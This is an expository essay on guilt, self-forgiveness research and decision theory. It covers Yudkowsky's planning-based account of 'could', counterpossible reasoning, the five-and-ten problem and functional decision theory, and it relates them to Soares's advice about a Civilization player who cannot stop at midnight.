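Making amends may relieve guilt better than days of regret or an argument about what was possible. Clarke and Rawling note that guilt can move people to apologize and put things right. Carpenter, Carlisle and Tsang (2014) found in one study that people who had made amends forgave themselves more, and in a second that making amends caused this increase, partly by making self-forgiveness seem morally acceptable.

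### Whether people improve when they forgive themselves

In a later addition to the series, Soares asks readers to imagine having a grown child who has failed exactly as they did. Most would feel protective towards the child, and he asks them to try to feel the same way towards themselves. He says they can do this without making excuses. The obvious worry is that people who are kind to themselves will stop trying.

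*Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 68 students named their biggest weakness. Some then spent three minutes writing to themselves about it with compassion, some wrote about their good qualities, and the rest wrote nothing. Afterwards, the students commented on their weakness, and two raters scored how changeable each student seemed to think it was, from 0 to 2. The compassionate group averaged 0.89, compared with 0.58 for those who wrote about their good qualities and 0.55 for those who wrote nothing. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and believing that a weakness can change doesn't mean that a person will change it.

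The second experiment is closer to Soares's subject. Breines and Chen asked 91 students to recall something they had done that still made them feel guilty. Students who then wrote to themselves kindly reported more desire to make amends and avoid repeating what they had done than those who wrote about their good qualities or did a pleasant distracting task.

The third study measured behaviour. According to Scientific American's *The Self-Compassion Solution*, 86 students took a hard vocabulary test and then studied for another. The researchers told some of them that many people found the test difficult and that they shouldn't be too hard on themselves. These students studied 33% longer than those told they must be intelligent, and 51% longer than those told nothing.

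These results count against the fear that self-kindness makes people lazy. They are weaker evidence against guilt, because no group was told to feel guiltier. In the second experiment, everyone began by recalling something they felt guilty about, and Breines and Chen doubted that self-compassion would help people who felt no guilt. That fits Soares's advice to keep the initial shock and drop what follows.

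Wohl, Pychyl and Bennett (2010) studied procrastination outside the laboratory by questioning 119 first-year students before each of two midterm exams. Students who forgave themselves for putting off work before the first exam procrastinated less before the second. According to The Psychologist, self-forgiveness was unrelated to marks in the first exam but predicted better marks in the second. Nobody assigned students to forgive themselves, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as already having a study plan.

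Later findings are mostly consistent with this but don't settle the matter. Martinčeková and Enright, in *The effects of self-forgiveness and shame-proneness on procrastination*, surveyed 217 students and found that those who were more forgiving of themselves procrastinated less, but a single survey can't show which came first. *A Randomized Control Trial of a Brief Self-Compassion Intervention* cites Ferrari and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 27 self-compassion studies, which found the largest effects on eating behaviour and rumination. Eating is the kind of habit Soares has in mind, but rumination and most of the other outcomes concern how people feel.

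Wohl also coauthored a study that reported a "dark side" of self-forgiveness. Among people who had forgiven themselves for overspending, those who believed they could change went on to spend somewhat more than those who believed they couldn't. The International Forgiveness Institute, which promotes forgiveness, objected that the effect appeared in only one of three analyses and that the average sum was just $74.06. The result is too fragile to be strong evidence against Soares, but it is reasonable to worry that a player who forgives himself and is sure he can change may feel safe starting another game the next day.

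## "Could" in Soares's decision theory

Soares thinks people could do some things they never do, but he doesn't explain in the essays what "could" means. Seven years earlier, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a meaning based on a simple planning program.

The program has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each of which turns one state into another. It labels as "reachable" every state that an action leads to from the starting state, then every state that an action leads to from those, and so on. Similarly, a driver who knows one road from San Jose to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley knows a way to make the whole trip. Once the program has labeled the goal, the actions that led there form a plan. The actions themselves have to count as reachable from the start, or the program would have nothing to search.

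Yudkowsky thinks human brains plan in a similar way, and that "I could" is how the label feels from the inside. "I could" means roughly "I would get there by doing this, if I wanted to." This is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. A planner that follows fixed rules will pick only one action, but it must first work out what would happen if it took each one. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, since he would fall if he chose to jump. Yet it may be physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain will never make that choice.

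Yudkowsky distinguishes this sense of "could" from another. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means there is some chance of one, not that the speaker could have one on demand. A Civilization player deciding at eight o'clock whether to start needs to know the chance that they will stop. When they blame themselves the next day by saying "I could have stopped", they mean they would have stopped if they had wanted to.

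It is hard to say whether the player would have stopped if they had wanted to, because at midnight they want both to go to bed and to play. If "want" means what they desire most strongly, the claim is true and their "could" is fine. If it means what they judge best, they did want to stop and it made no difference, so their "could" is broken. Soares must mean something like the second, since he puts choice nodes where a person's judgement settles what they do. Yudkowsky's planner has no gap between judgement and action, because it carries out whichever action it ranks highest.

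### After the decision

Yudkowsky's opening example is in the past tense: "I could have decided not to rescue that toddler from the burning orphanage." His account allows such statements, because it is still true after the rescue that the rescuer would have left the toddler there if they had wanted to.

The blogger dkl9 (2023) takes a stronger view in *"Could" doesn't apply after-the-fact*. Before an event, "could" expresses uncertainty about whether it will happen. Afterwards no uncertainty remains, so if you didn't punch someone yesterday, you could not have punched them. dkl9 challenges readers to name any other difference between something that could have happened but didn't and something that couldn't have happened.

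Reachability is such a difference. If the player had decided at eight not to play, they would have stayed away from the game, but no decision would have let them cure Alzheimer's by snapping their fingers. On dkl9's view, both would be equally impossible by the next morning, so Soares would have no earlier choice to look for.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that counterfactuals before and after a decision are the same. Write *f* for a person's way of deciding, *x* for the situation and *c* for an option they don't take. Someone still deciding asks what will happen if they choose *c*, and someone looking back asks what would have happened if they had chosen it. Both are asking "What if *f*(*x*) = *c*?" The argument seems right about the consequences of an option, but it doesn't settle whether the option was available.

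### Listing the options and comparing them

Soares and his MIRI colleague Benja Fallenstein start *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014; extended version 2015) with an obvious recipe for making a decision: list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the best. The first two steps are difficult. A deterministic program will take only one action, so it isn't clear which others it "could have taken", or what would have happened if it had taken them.

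They think the first step may be especially hard when the boundary between the program and its surroundings is unclear. They mention an experiment with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection. In a simulation, it would have evolved a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. On real hardware, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up oscillations from nearby computers. Presumably nobody had listed this among the things it could do, so that list was too short, unlike the Civilization player's, which is too long.

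Soares and Fallenstein set the first step aside and focus on the second. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent compares actions by what each would cause. It can use a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and a single node represents its action. The agent cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to a particular action, and follows the outgoing arrows to the result.

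They think this goes wrong in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's action causes the other's, so a causal decision theorist treats the chance that the other cooperates as a fixed number *p*. The expected payoffs are then

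cooperate: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*

defect: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But the programs are identical and will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the programs should cooperate.

Many philosophers disagree and say that defecting is rational, since it can't make the other program defect. Soares and Fallenstein reply that someone writing a program to play against its own copy shouldn't make it defect. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other program matches the first nine times out of ten, cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2.

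### Supposing the impossible

To reason in this way, a program has to suppose first that it cooperates and then that it defects. But a fixed program gives only one answer to a given problem, so one of these suppositions is logically impossible, like supposing that two and two make five. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles. The paper is in the proceedings of a conference held in Berlin less than a month before "Where coulds go" appeared.

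Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox account, every counterpossible (a conditional with an impossible antecedent) is true, so it is true both that whales would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave exactly as they do. This doesn't help a program compare its options, because every claim about what would happen if it took an action it won't take would also be true.

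Soares and Fallenstein point out that some counterpossibles seem much better than others. For example, computer scientists can discuss how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. This discussion would make sense even if someone had proved that P does not equal NP.

One of their two attempts at a theory uses a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each. It recommends the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it recommends cooperating.

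The procedure can fail badly when it assesses a different program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program being assessed always outputs Low. The procedure first looks for an action that leads to 3, and happens to try Med before High. It is easy to prove that the program never outputs Med. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so there is also a proof that "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". The procedure therefore recommends Med, even though High is worth more.

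This can't happen when the procedure assesses itself. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could prove by the same trick that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to take that action, contradicting the first proof, or take another action that does lead to the best outcome. Self-assessment is therefore safe only for an idealized procedure with unlimited computing power and an environment without chance. Soares and Fallenstein still find the procedure's failure when assessing other programs troubling, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to think about actions not taken.

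### Programs and players

The papers and the essay share some vocabulary. In the papers, the "action node" is the point in the graph that represents the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein worry about treating an action as an "atomic node", because a detailed description would show a mass of transistors or neurons. In the essay, Soares treats reading a whole novel as an atomic action and tells people to find out which action nodes work. The essay doesn't mention the papers, so any connection is an inference, and anyone who draws decision trees would naturally talk about nodes.

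A better reason to connect them is that the essay addresses how people identify their options, a step that Soares and Fallenstein set aside in the case of machines. The player mistakenly counts "stop at midnight" as an option, and Soares's remedy is to find out by experiment what the options are.

The graph also helps explain how a player might make this mistake. To find out what would happen if they stopped at midnight, they can reasonably cut the arrows leading into that action, ignore their tiredness and the pull of the game, and conclude that they would sleep better. But to find out whether they will stop, they need those arrows, because tiredness and the pull of the game keep them playing. A player who imagines stopping, sees how well it would turn out, and concludes that they will manage it has used the wrong graph for the second question.

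The comparison is limited, because it would be a contradiction for a fixed program that outputs Low to output Med, but a player can stop at midnight without contradicting any theorem, and most players occasionally do. To follow Soares's advice, people need a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely they are to stop. They don't need a theory of counterpossibles, which philosophers still debate.

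### Beliefs that make themselves true

Predicting your own behaviour carries a risk. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, keeps the one it takes, and is designed to get as much money as possible. Before choosing, the program searches for a proof about what each choice would give it. If it finds a proof that taking the five is worth more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

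Surprisingly, a program that searches for long enough takes the five. If there were a proof of the statement "If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0," the program would find it and take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because the program doesn't take the ten and anything follows from a falsehood. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, proving this is enough to prove the statement itself. The program therefore finds a proof and takes the five. Because it never takes the ten, it never observes that doing so would have got it 10.

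The belief "I never stop" might work in the same way. A player who believes it may see no point in setting an alarm for eleven, and so play until four again. If they stay away from the game instead, they avoid the late night but don't find out whether they have become better at stopping. Soares's advice to pretend you have no willpower carries some of this risk, and his promise never to rescue yourself carries more, because keeping that promise means playing on.

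The player only partly resembles the program, whose belief comes from a trick of logic. The player's belief usually comes from a long run of late nights, and the player can test it by asking a friend to phone at eleven one evening and then starting a game. It is sensible for the player to assume that they won't stop, but to check now and then.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example that depends on probabilities instead of proofs. Eve can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Eve uses evidential decision theory, which treats her own actions as evidence about the world. If she is nearly certain that she takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a cosmic ray had hit her. So she takes the $1, and her belief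 stays accurate.

A player who has only ever stopped early when ill could make a similar mistake by thinking of an early night as a sign of illness. But going to bed at eleven wouldn't make them ill. They should use their record to estimate how likely they are to stop, and work out separately what stopping would lead to.

Programmers can protect a program from this kind of self-knowledge with the "chicken rule", which a commenter describes under the forum post *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*. The program does the opposite of anything it proves about its own behaviour, so it can't prove what it will do without contradicting itself. The rule doesn't help the player, because someone who could reliably do the opposite of what their record predicts wouldn't need the help Soares's essay offers.

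### Functional decision theory

Soares continued this work in functional decision theory, which he and Yudkowsky set out in 2017. In this theory, an agent treats its way of deciding as a mathematical function and asks which output of that function would give the best result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, both compute the same function, so the agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates.

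Soares and Levinstein (2017) defend functional decision theory with a problem about a traveller in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later published in *The Journal of Philosophy* (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Death tells the traveller in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly, and decided yesterday which city to visit. The traveller can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Causal decision theory treats Death's location as already fixed, so a traveller who expects to stay has reason to flee, and one who expects to flee has reason to stay. Soares and Levinstein suppose that this traveller more or less tosses a coin, and dies in either city. Under functional decision theory, the traveller accepts that Death will be wherever they go, so they stay in Damascus and save the dollar.

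Yudkowsky and Soares use the same story to criticize a false "could have". A causal decision theorist who fled to Aleppo and met Death there thinks they could have survived by staying in Damascus. But if they had been going to stay, Death would have predicted it and come to Damascus.

This is the closest Soares's technical work comes to the essay's subject, but it involves a different mistake. The traveller could have stayed, and is wrong only about what would have happened as a result. The Civilization player is right about what would have happened after stopping, but mistakenly believes that stopping was possible.

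Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss willpower. Someone values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. If they follow causal decision theory, they reason that going today won't make them go next week, so they skip it, and they reason the same way every time. If they follow functional decision theory, they see that next week's decision will be just like today's, so if they decide to go today, they will decide to go next time too. Forty visits would cost them $40,000, much less than getting fit is worth to them, so they go.

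This is close to Ainslie's suggestion that a smoker should treat one cigarette as a test case, and a player could apply it to turn 347. It seems to conflict with the essay, in which Soares says that the choice is over by then. But an agent in the gym example always does what it decides to do, while the essay is about people who very often don't. Functional decision theory might help them work out what to decide at midnight, but Soares doubts that deciding then will have much effect.

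The theory's best-known difficulty concerns two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor put in the million only if they expected you to leave the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares say you should leave the thousand. They admit feeling some pull towards the idea that an agent "could" take both at this point, but answer that people inclined to do so nearly always find the second box empty. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it is rational to take both, since that is guaranteed to leave you $1,000 richer than taking only the million. He accepts that people who take one box usually end up with more money, but denies that this makes their choice rational.

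Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what an agent "really" can and cannot do. They compare the imagined outcomes of different actions to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to make a decision but doesn't have to believe. That suits a theory about choosing among given options, but it offers little to someone who wants to know whether they could have stopped playing at midnight.

### Whether people need counterpossibles

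Yudkowsky and Soares say that the "main drawback" of functional decision theory, compared with causal decision theory, is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek argues that the problem rarely arises for people.

His argument depends on an ambiguity in the question "What if my decision procedure had recommended something else?" "My decision procedure" may mean the particular mathematical function you actually use. The supposition is then impossible, because a function can't have a different output for the same input. Or it may mean whichever procedure you happen to use, and then the supposition is possible, because you might have used a different one. Kocurek thinks the second reading suits most people, since they don't know exactly how they make decisions. The first matters only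 to someone who is certain which function they use, perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A more realistic case is an artificial agent that can read its own source code.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a similar solution. They argue that if you merely imagine using a different procedure, you must also imagine that everyone who predicts you predicts the new behaviour, which brings back the original difficulty. Kocurek has a reasonable answer where the predictor has studied you, because the predictor would have noticed if you had been a different sort of person. It is less clear that this works for two identical programs in separate rooms, because if one had used a different procedure, the other might still have used the old one.

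Kocurek also thinks the problem is solvable for artificial agents. He suggests that someone who supposes a logical impossibility is reinterpreting the words that state it, then asking what would be true on the new interpretation. He concedes that this isn't a complete theory, because people consider only a few reasonable reinterpretations, and which ones count as reasonable depends on the context. Logicians still work on the subject, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). If anyone replied directly to Kocurek in 2025 or 2026, the reply is not well known.
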